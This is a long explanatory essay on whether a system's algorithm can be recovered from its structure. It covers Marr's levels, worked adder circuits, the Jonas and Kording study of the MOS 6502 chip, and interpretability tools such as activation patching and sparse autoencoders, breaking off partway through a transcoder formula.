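# Recovering the algorithm a system runs: reading its structure or reconstructing its behaviour

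## What it means to recover an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. A researcher with access to a network can read every number in it, but wants to know the procedure those numbers implement. Neuroscientists have long had a similar problem with brains, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them, as does its best-known warning. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran standard neuroscience analyses on a chip whose every transistor and wire they knew, and did not get a meaningful account of how it processes information. How much this result should worry people who study neural networks depends on what would have counted as success, and they disagree about that.

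### Neural networks, and why the weights are not enough

A neural network is a long arithmetic calculation made up of many small pieces of the same kind, called units. The Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* use the standard definition of a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units are usually arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and those of the last layer are the network's output.

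A single unit in a neural network can act as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the unit has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of −2 on each, and a bias of 3, and that it outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The total is 3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and −1 when both are, so the unit outputs 0 only in the last case. We can work out this function from the weights and bias because there are only three numbers and four cases to check.

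Developers set the weights of a large network by training it rather than by hand. They start from random weights, run the network on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only this training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown, unlike other machines, which are built.

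Anyone with a network's weights can calculate its output for any input, and can also stop the calculation midway, change an activation and let it continue. But the weights have no labels showing which activations matter for a given task, what an activation stands for, or where one step of the procedure ends and the next begins. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that networks' solutions take the form of billions of weighted connections, so computer scientists now have systems they built but do not understand.

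Size is only part of what makes a network hard to understand. In the blog post *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, the programmer Casey Primozic describes training a network with 422 weights and biases to add two eight-bit numbers. The network learned to do so without error, but Primozic could not tell how it worked from looking through those weights and biases.

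### Marr's three levels

The usual way of describing what is missing comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry out those steps.

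Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because addition fits how people think shopping should work. Buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The register might add using ordinary decimal digits, starting with the rightmost column and carrying when a column passes nine. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm with quite different parts. Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

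"The algorithm" therefore belongs to the middle level. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the weights, the matrix multiplications that use them and the underlying hardware at the implementation level. Researchers already know essentially everything at that level, but they lack an account of the two levels above it.

Some researchers use the word "algorithm" less strictly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learn modular addition, in which totals wrap round as on a clock face. It attributes much of the confusion over whether these networks learn the same thing to comparisons that mixed up Marr's levels. Yet it places its own "universal abstract algorithm" at Marr's computational level rather than his algorithmic level. Two researchers who both report finding the algorithm may therefore have found different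 kinds of thing.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled. The task and the hardware limit the choice of algorithm but still leave many options. Marr therefore urged extreme caution in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of neurons, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Marr believed an algorithm is easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the mechanism that runs it.

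Behaviour can also be evidence about the algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Marr and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first algorithm for stereo vision as an account of the brain, mainly because of evidence from human perception. Ku and colleagues similarly place the study of language models' systematic errors and similarity judgements at the algorithmic level, and place tools that look inside the network at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, expect those tools to recover algorithms. If Ku and colleagues are right, researchers still have to infer the algorithm from what the tools measure.

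### One adder, three constructions

A full adder, the circuit that adds one column of a binary sum, shows how much the levels can differ. It takes three bits: the column's two digits, A and B, and the carry from the column to the right, C. It outputs two bits, the digit to write down and the carry to pass on.

| A | B | C (carry in) | Carry out | Sum digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
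| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

These eight rows are the adder's entire behaviour. The textbook circuit produces them with five logic gates of three types: XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ; AND, which outputs 1 when both are 1; and OR, which outputs 1 when at least one is. One XOR gate takes A and B and outputs a result, P. A second XOR gate takes P and C and outputs the sum digit. Two AND gates and an OR gate compute the carry out, which is 1 if A and B are both 1 or if P and C are both 1.

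An engineer with only NAND gates can build the same adder from nine of them:

- N1 = NAND(A, B)
- N2 = NAND(A, N1)
- N3 = NAND(B, N1)
- P = NAND(N2, N3)
- N5 = NAND(P, C)
- N6 = NAND(P, N5)
- N7 = NAND(C, N5)
- Sum digit = NAND(N6, N7)
- Carry out = NAND(N1, N5)

The parts are all different, but the algorithm is the same at the level an engineer would describe it. This circuit also works out whether A and B differ, holds the answer on a wire, and compares it with C. However, it doesn't contain the textbook version's AND gate, and no wire carries that gate's value, although N1 carries the opposite value.

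Two units of a neural network can also perform this addition. Each outputs 1 if its total is positive. The first gives weight 1 to each of the three inputs and has a bias of −1.5, so it outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1. This output is the carry. The second gives weight 1 to each input and −2 to the carry, with a bias of −0.5, and its output is the sum digit. This adder counts the ones and writes the count in binary. It never computes whether A and B differ, and P appears nowhere in it, but its outputs are the same in all eight rows.

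The textbook adder and the NAND adder share a behaviour and an algorithm but not their parts, while the two-unit adder shares only the behaviour. A list of parts doesn't determine what a machine does, because NAND gates alone can build any logic function. The complete list of parts and wires (for a chip, the netlist) does determine the behaviour, since one can calculate every row of the truth table from it. It is disputed whether one can derive the algorithm from the netlist with the same certainty.

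The table of sums also leaves out how long the addition takes. To add longer numbers, engineers can chain full adders so that each passes its carry to the next. A 32-bit chain can need 65 gate delays before the last digit settles, whereas a design that computes the carries in advance finishes sooner. Both designs give the same sums, but an observer can distinguish them by timing them.

Primozic's network resembled the counting adder, although Primozic had expected logic gates that pass carries from column to column. After repeatedly rounding the weights that were close to simple values and letting training continue, Primozic saw that many weights doubled from one bit to the next. Resistances double in the same way in a digital-to-analog converter, which turns a string of bits into one voltage. The first layer therefore added the two numbers in a single step, as quantities. Its activations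 rose and fell in waves as the total grew, with different periods for different units. Binary digits also flip at regular intervals as one counts upward, so the later layers only had to combine the waves and sharpen them into digits. Someone who knew only that the network adds perfectly and how chips add would have wrongly guessed that it used logic gates and carries.

### Lesions, features, circuits and ground truth

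Lesioning a system means disabling one part and seeing what behaviour is lost; machine-learning researchers call this ablation. If the AND gate that joins A and B in the textbook adder fails and always outputs 0, six of the eight rows are still correct. The other two give totals that are two too low, with 1 + 1 giving 0 and 1 + 1 + 1 giving 1. The corresponding fault in the NAND adder leaves N1 stuck at 1. The same two rows fail, but their totals are only one too low, with 1 + 1 giving 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 giving 2. The results differ because the NAND adder uses N1 to work out P as well as the carry, so the fault makes P wrong too. The effect of a lesion therefore depends on how the part is connected to the rest of the system as well as on what the part does.

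A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. In the first two adders, "A and B differ" is a feature with its own wire. In neural networks, a feature seldom has its own unit. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single units respond to several kinds of feature, so researchers often look for a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across many units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers must posit them before looking for them.

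In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers credit with producing a particular behaviour. The term comes from electronics, but unlike electrical engineers, interpretability researchers have to decide on a circuit's boundaries after the network has been built.

Ground truth is the real mechanism of a test system, known in advance because someone built it in. Because Jonas and Kording studied a chip, they could compare their results with what engineers already knew about it. Researchers have no ground truth for most trained networks, and a false explanation that happens to fit the data can look exactly like a true one.

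### Three things called simulation

People often say that someone understands a system if they can simulate it. The word covers at least three different achievements.

Emulation means running an exact copy of a system part by part. A program that steps through an adder's nine NAND gates emulates the adder, even if the program's author has never heard of addition. Jonas and Kording studied a software copy of a chip, which tracked every transistor and ran old video games. Anyone who can run a neural network has already emulated it, but they still have to study it to understand how it works.

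Reconstruction goes further by requiring a separate, simpler model that runs and reproduces the behaviour. For the adder, "count the ones" is enough. Jonas and Kording mention a test of this kind, whether one could replace a brain region with a synthetic part, alongside the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's test of whether one could fix a broken radio. The model has to be simpler because a lookup table can also reproduce any adder, but for two 64-bit numbers it would need about 3 × 10³⁸ rows. Brevity alone is not enough, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously more enlightening.

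Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate stages match as well. "Count the ones" matches the textbook adder's outputs perfectly but not its intermediate stages. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) makes the same distinction for brains. A circuit that produces the right behaviour with a different algorithm shows how the brain could work but leaves open how it actually works.

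The third achievement is a person's ability to predict what the system will do. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding roughly this way, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The knowledge has to be of the right kind. van Bree observes that one can predict a car's speed very well from its speedometer without learning anything about what drives the car. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues report in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (2022) that philosophers almost universally agree that a person can memorise a correct explanation without understanding it. According to the most prominent account, such a person lacks the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different.

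The adder shows why that ability goes beyond reconstruction. Someone who knows the rule "count the ones" can fill in all eight rows without tracing a gate. But they cannot use the rule to predict what 1 + 1 will give after the fault described above, because the answer is 0 in one adder and 1 in the other.

Much of the argument over interpretability depends on which of these achievements a person has in mind. If emulation is enough, Jonas and Kording's chip was already understood before they began. A researcher might meet the reconstruction standard for a network while getting its inner steps wrong, and whether that is a failure depends on what the model is for. Under the prediction standard, a person with limited time and memory has to make the predictions, and a true account of a network might be too long for anyone to use. The central question is whether tools that examine the inside of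 a trained network can recover the steps it really takes, in a form simpler than the network itself, and how anyone could tell without a ground truth to check against.

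## The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscientists have no ground truth for the brain, which Jonas describes as a trap in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Researchers need the data to tell whether an analysis is useful, but they can't tell whether the data will be useful until they have tested the analysis. To get around this, Jonas and Kording tested the analyses on a microprocessor from 1975 to see whether they would lead to the account of the chip that engineering students learn.

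### From a chip to a netlist

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple II and, in slightly altered versions, the Atari 2600 and Nintendo game consoles. Its designers drew it by hand, and no digital plan existed. Archaeology magazine's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* reports that the creator of the original schematic no longer knows where it is. Programmers knew which instructions the chip executed, but according to Visual 6502's *F.A.Q*, almost nobody except the original designers understood how the physical chip executed them.

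In 2009, Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman set out to recover the 6502's design from the chip itself, in a spare-time project called Visual 6502. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes the method. James dissolved the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the surface through a microscope in 72 overlapping shots, then stripped the chip down to its silicon base and photographed it again. The team spent about two months trying to trace the photographs with software, but dirt and damage on the chip produced so many false shapes that tracing by hand, which took James about a month, was quicker.

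The team needed only geometry to get from the tracing to a netlist. On a chip of this kind, a transistor forms wherever a thin wire of polysilicon crosses a strip of conducting silicon, and the voltage on the wire controls whether current can flow along the strip. A program can therefore overlay the traced layers, find each transistor at a crossing, and list what it connects. The team made eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught all of them while tracing. James and colleagues point out in their conference slides that they ended up with a working chip "without having to know a thing about CPU instructions".

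The netlist has 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The chip also has transistors that pull wires up towards the supply voltage. The team couldn't photograph the layer that identifies them, so they inferred 1,018 of them from the layout.

To run the netlist, a simulator flips the clock input, works out which wires the switched-on transistors now connect, updates the transistors those wires control, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Visual 6502 acknowledges that the model is idealised. It switches transistors instantly, ignores resistance and leakage, and treats a wire briefly connected to both power and ground as grounded. These simplifications don't seem to matter much. The team reconstructed the Atari's video chip in the same way, and the two simulated chips together produced frames of Space Invaders. Archaeology reports that one enthusiast loaded the 6502 netlist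 into a programmable chip, plugged it into a real Atari 2600 and ran games.

The Visual 6502 team built an emulator in the part-by-part sense. Gamers use the word differently, for a program written from a chip's published specifications that imitates the chip's instructions without modelling any transistors.

### Three games and a definition of success

Jonas and Kording used a faster version of the simulator, which ran about 1,000 clock cycles per second. The real chip ran about a million, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Russ Cox, 2011). At every step, the simulator gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a level of detail no neuroscientist has for a brain. This came to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

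Jonas and Kording used three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", the equivalent of what a laboratory animal does while researchers record from it. They also tried Asteroids but kept the three that reliably produced a picture. They simulated ten seconds of each game, which came to more than 250 frames. The chip only started the games up. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware for the joystick.

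Jonas and Kording thought the chip was closer in scale and specialisation to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, than to a mouse. They also listed differences between the chip and a brain, most of which should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has one physical type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It always does the same thing from the same starting state, and an experimenter can change anything in it at will.

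They also described in advance what a satisfying understanding would look like. A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, those signals connect two registers (small stores that each hold one byte) to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds their contents and stores the result. The next instruction might write that result back to memory.

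Each part in this account is made of smaller parts. The arithmetic unit contains a byte-wide adder, which is built partly from one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone can follow the cycle without thinking about transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the analyses would at least guide them towards a description of this kind.

### Sorting transistors by their wiring

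The netlist is the chip's equivalent of a connectome, so they began with the wiring alone. They already had a method for this from Jonas and Kording (2015), *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*. It assumes that every cell belongs to one of an unknown number of hidden types, and that the chance of a connection between two cells depends only on their types and the distance between them. It then searches for the assignment of types that best accounts for the observed wiring. On 950 cells from a mouse retina, the method produced groups that closely matched the broad classes anatomists use but missed many of their finer distinctions.

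On the chip, they applied it to a region containing three registers, called X, Y and S. One of the resulting groups consisted of clocked transistors, which hold a bit from one moment to the next. Two others served mostly as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another controlled whether the three registers took data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

The 2015 paper presented this as a success because the method had identified types that a computer architect would recognise. Two years later, Jonas and Kording reprinted the result, called it "superficially impressive", and wrote that they were still nowhere near understanding how the processor works.

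Both judgements seem fair. Chip designers do reuse patterns of transistors, and the method found some of them. But Jonas and Kording needed the chip's schematics to learn what each group did. All the transistors are physically alike, so a "type" here is a kind of position in the wiring. Someone who learns that a transistor belongs to an inverter still doesn't know which signal is inverted or why.

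### Breaking one transistor at a time

Unlike wiring data, lesions can in principle show which parts a behaviour depends on. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to lesion every transistor separately, then tried to start each game. They counted a game as lost if the system never drew its first frame. Each lesion forced a transistor's input high, which left the transistor permanently switched on, although press coverage described the transistors as knocked out or shut down.

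| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The numbers add up to 3,511, one more transistor than the chip has. Jonas and Kording gave the same counts in their 2016 preprint and don't explain the extra transistor in either version, but the error makes no difference to their argument.

Disabling any one of the 186 transistors stops one game and leaves the other two running. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude from this that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor, because no transistor is specific to any game. Transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two bits, which the programs of all three games use.

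The adder made of nine NAND gates shows how a general-purpose part can look specialised. In a chip of this kind, a NAND gate has two transistors in series between its output and ground, one for each input, and the output falls to 0 only when both are on. If the transistor for input A in the adder's first gate sticks on, that gate outputs the opposite of B, whatever A is. Six of the eight rows of the adder's truth table are still correct. In the other two, where A is 0 and B is 1, the result is one too high, so 0 + 1 gives 2, while 1 + 0 still gives 1.

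A game will start normally if its opening code never puts a 0 and then a 1 into that column, and may crash if it does. The transistor has the same job in both cases, which is to pass A to a gate. A Donkey Kong transistor could become harmless to remove if a programmer swapped the order of two numbers in the code.

In the preprint, Jonas and Kording raised the idea that such transistors might be "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published paper they changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is more accurate because each transistor is necessary for that game, given that program and that kind of damage. They don't expect the list to apply to other games.

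The larger groups aren't much more informative. Any fault that stops the clock or prevents the chip from fetching instructions will stop every program, so the 1,560 fatal transistors probably include parts with very different jobs, which the lesions don't distinguish. Some of the 1,565 harmless transistors may belong to circuits that the start-up code never used.

Jonas and Kording accept that a larger lesion, such as destroying the whole video chip, would separate graphics from the rest of the computation. They don't think this would amount to understanding, because knowing where a function is located is only an early step towards knowing how it works. They also grant that a single cell matters a great deal in some simple nervous systems, and mention H1, a fly neuron whose loss can visibly change behaviour. Jonas told Science News, for *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the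 brain*, that the gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps the chip compute is "incredibly vast".

### Pixel brightness and coordinated switching

Much of what neuroscientists know about single neurons comes from tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some property of the outside world, such as the angle of a line on a screen. Transistors don't fire, so Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. They then plotted every transistor's recent spiking against the brightness of the pixel just displayed. They used Space Invaders because its pixels were spread most evenly across brightness levels, although no game had more than a few levels.

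A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some responded most to one particular brightness, like a textbook neuron, and others had more complicated tuning curves. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and they know from the chip's design that none of the five is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness.

They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. If the screen is mostly dark while the chip runs one stretch of code and brighter while it runs another, any transistor busier during the second stretch will appear tuned to bright pixels. Tuning is hard to interpret in brains even without such coincidences. A neuron can look tuned to a quantity because it computes that quantity, supplies something the computation needs, or receives the result.

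To study groups of transistors, they then chose 64 at random from those with close to average activity and recorded which ones spiked together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Nearly all pairs were weakly correlated or uncorrelated. When they compared the real data with a shuffled version, they found that treating the transistors as independent described the whole group badly, even though such weak correlations would normally suggest independence.

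The two results are compatible because small correlations add up. If n units each vary by the same amount and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number active at once is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent units. With 64 units and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15.

Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in neural tissue, and often hope to use this pattern to learn how neurons interact. Interactions on the chip are about as simple as they could be, since transistors just switch connections between wires. If such different systems produce such similar statistics, the statistics can't be very good evidence of what kind of interaction produced them.

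### Rhythms and causal arrows

An electrode in a brain often picks up the summed activity of many cells near its tip, called the local field potential. To get a similar signal from the chip, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors, using weights that decreased with distance over about half a millimetre, and smoothed the result over time. The chip measures only about 4 by 3.5 millimetres, so each average combined a good deal of circuitry.

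The resulting traces looked a lot like recordings from a brain. Their power fell with frequency, roughly following a power law, and different regions had different rhythms. Some neuroscientists treat such a power law as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself at the boundary between order and disorder. They have also proposed that regional rhythms give clues to how parts of the brain communicate.

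Neither idea helps with the 6502. Jonas and Kording find it very hard to attribute criticality to a processor, and they regard the particular frequencies and their locations as by-products of the computation. A program that repeats a loop makes some transistors switch at regular intervals, but the interval doesn't reveal what the loop is for. They were surprised by the result, because they had expected a chip to show much more sharply peaked frequencies.

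They used the same averages, from five regions of the chip with known functions, to look for causes. One signal "Granger-causes" another, after the economist Clive Granger, if knowing its past improves predictions of the other signal beyond what the other signal's own past allows. They applied a version of this test that also takes the remaining regions into account.

Some of the inferred arrows were correct. The decoder does affect the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and the registers do affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong, the test also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the other registers.

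The false link in the decoder may appear because both parts receive the same instruction, and two signals that share an unrecorded source can easily help predict each other. Jonas and Kording could tell the correct arrows from the false ones only because they knew how the chip worked. A neuroscientist with the same diagram for five brain areas would have no such knowledge to check it against. Even if every arrow were correct, the diagram would show that the registers influence the accumulator, but not that the chip was adding.

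### Six components and 25 signals

For their last analysis, Jonas and Kording used all 3,510 transistors together. Neuroscientists who record from thousands of cells usually try to summarise the activity with a few underlying patterns, and one technique for this is non-negative matrix factorisation. The data form a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. The technique approximates X as closely as possible by the product WH of two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers. Each row of H is a pattern of activity over time, and each row of W gives the amounts of these patterns that combine to approximate one transistor's activity.

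They fitted six patterns to the first 100,000 time steps of each game, having found by trial that six gave the most interpretable results. Then they compared the patterns from Space Invaders with 25 chip signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock. Another followed a second clock signal that is high when the first is low. A third followed the read-write signal, which switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

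These are the best results in the study. The 6502 runs on a two-phase clock, and the analysis found it among thousands of mixed signals without any information about what each transistor did. Neuroscientists usually take a match like this as a sign that the variable matters to the brain, and the same inference would have been correct for the chip.

Jonas and Kording still say that it reveals little about how the processor handles information. The read-write signal shows when the chip is writing to memory, but not what it writes or how it arrived at that value. They add in the preprint that signals this widespread would probably have shown up in much cruder recordings. The comparison also depended on already having 25 labelled signals. Without the labels, someone would have had to guess that a regular alternation was a clock. Six patterns and 25 signals make 150 possible matches, and Jonas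 and Kording say that the ones they show are particularly interpretable.

### What they blamed, and what they would change

Some of the failure was due to the experiments. Since Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of three games, the chip went through a narrow range of states and never used many of its abilities. They also had no control over which instructions it was carrying out. They think the lesions could have been more meaningful if they had made the processor repeat one arithmetic operation.

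Custom code of this sort might be possible on a simulated chip, but they point out that nobody can do the equivalent with an animal. They also acknowledge that their factorisation could capture only linear relationships, while transistors combine signals in non-linear ways, and that turning transistor states into spikes may have introduced artefacts. They add that their methods were the classic ones graduate students learn, so newer techniques might do somewhat better.

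The published paper includes a list of remedies that isn't in the preprint. The first is cleaner experiments, which for lesions would mean controlling the exact code that the processor runs. For example, an experimenter who can choose the inputs to the adder with the stuck transistor will soon find that 0 + 1 gives 2 while 1 + 0 gives 1, which narrows down the location of the fault far more than observing that Donkey Kong doesn't start.

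Better theory would also have helped. They write that they could have looked for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them. Professional reverse engineers do this with chips. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of their work, describes programs that search a netlist for chains of carries, which suggest arithmetic, or for patterns of XOR gates from which the programs can piece together half adders, simple adders with no carry coming in. Once an analyst guesses what a piece of circuitry does, a formal proof can confirm the guess.

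These methods start from the same sort of netlist that Jonas and Kording had, but their users know what designers tend to build. Getting from recognised parts to an algorithm is still hard, because what a circuit does next often depends on the data it is processing, and the results of separate analyses are still difficult to combine. The survey describes one project that obtained a Python program reproducing a circuit's behaviour, but the work included tracing simulation results by hand.

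Jonas and Kording consider the range of possible theories of the brain unbelievably large. They think that if the brain is simple, somebody may guess a model and eventually confirm it by experiment, but if it isn't, this approach may never succeed.

Their remaining suggestion is better methods of data analysis, especially ones that search explicitly for hierarchy or combine information from several processors. Apart from the regional averages, everything they tried worked directly on individual transistors, and none of it could reveal that some transistors make up a gate, several gates make up an adder, and the adder belongs to an arithmetic unit. In slides for a talk on the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording goes through the analyses and considers how to make each one work. For tuning curves, he proposes running many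 programs and relating the activity to the instructions. For factorisation, he proposes using far more data from far more varied states. For the group correlations, the rhythms and Granger causality, he writes only "No idea!"

Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015. He told Science News that some people there said they'd had the same idea ten years earlier and never got around to it, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful colleagues already believed. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" because brains and chips differ in so many ways. A separate dispute concerns whether the result applies to systems that learn, including neural networks.

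The simulation ran the games and the analyses explained very little, but Jonas and Kording didn't conclude that a system can be understood only by simulating it. They credited the netlist with making the simulation possible and treated understanding the computation as a further problem, which they called "incredibly difficult" even with a complete wiring diagram. They thought neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, though not with the approaches they were using at the time. They recommended that neuroscientists try their methods on processors and other systems with a known ground truth before relying on them for brains.

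## The view that the algorithm can be read from the structure

Jonas and Kording knew the state of every transistor but had no analysis that could show which transistors belonged together. Many interpretability researchers think the equivalent problem is solvable for neural networks. They expect that once they have divided a network into the right parts, they can work out its algorithm from the parts, their connections and their activity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) even defines mechanistic interpretability as the translation of a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. This approach, structure-reading, has had its clearest successes on very small networks. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to commercial language models.

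### Weights as a compiled program

Programmers write code in languages such as C, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions without variable names or comments. Reverse engineers can often work out from the binary what the program does. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compares networks to such programs. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matches them up like this:

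| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Unit, or feature direction |

Olah's main argument for reading the "binary" is that nobody can test every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. An engineer can understand a 64-bit adder from a diagram of 320 gates, which covers every sum, though nobody could check every row of the adder's truth table. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every input, so someone who understood them could foresee behaviour that no test had covered.

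One could reply that only realistic inputs matter. Olah once favoured this idea but came to think that even realistic inputs vary in too many ways. For example, another object could enter any photograph from any side.

A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has to decide which stretches of memory form a variable and then what each variable means. Olah thinks finding the equivalent of variables in a neural network is arguably the central task of interpretability, and he expects reverse-engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large program.

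Professional reverse engineers rarely try to recover a whole program, according to Itay Yona, an expert in the field. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's notes from a call with him. Yona explained that experts run the program on many inputs, guess how a programmer would have written it, and look closely only at the code that could confirm or refute the guess. To find where Photoshop checks its serial number, for instance, they can enter a wrong number, pause the program when the error box appears, and see which functions led there.

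Reverse engineering a compiled program depends on knowing how people write software. Programs also store images and text in standard formats, whereas finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work, as Nanda notes. The comparison with compiled programs therefore supports the claim that a description of a mechanism can be shorter than a list of its behaviours, but it doesn't show that a network has variables people would recognise.

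### Activation patching

Most of this research is about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how these numbers travel through the layers in a "residual stream" that works like shared memory. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which consist of ordinary units, process the information at each position. At the end, the transformer computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

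Activation patching is a way to find which of a network's components matter for a behaviour. A researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, runs the network on the first, and saves its activations. They then run the network on the second input, but replace one activation with its saved value and let the calculation continue. If the output moves towards the one for the first input, the replaced activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Repeating this for many activations shows where the relevant information is.

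In the textbook adder described earlier, for example, when A and B are 0 and the incoming carry is 1, the wire P is 0 and the total is 1. When A is 1 and B is 0, P is 1. If we copy this value of P into the first calculation, the total becomes 2, which is the correct answer when exactly one of A and B is 1 and the incoming carry is 1. This is good evidence that the rest of the circuit uses P as a signal of whether A and B differ.

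Patching has an advantage over Jonas and Kording's lesions, which held a transistor in one state throughout a game. A patch inserts a value that the network produces on some other input, although the resulting combination of values may never occur in normal use. Patching still shows only where information is. If a unit responds to five unrelated things, patching it changes all five.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

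One explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. Researchers try to separate these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

If x is the list of activations at some point in the network, the autoencoder first computes a list of feature activations a = f(W₁x), where f sets most of them to zero. It then computes a reconstruction x̂ = W₂a. The list a is usually much longer than x. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to reduce both the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty on how many features are active or how strongly. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, so each feature tends to correspond to something that recurs in the data.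 Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the next layer uses it. A transcoder comes closer to describing that use. It is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, rather than to reproduce the activations it receives, so it can replace the layer. Like the autoencoder, it uses few features at a time.

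Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer l, the features and the predicted MLP output are:

- aˡ = JumpReLU(Wˡ xˡ)
- ŷˡ = V¹ˡ a¹ + V²ˡ a² + … + Vˡˡ aˡ

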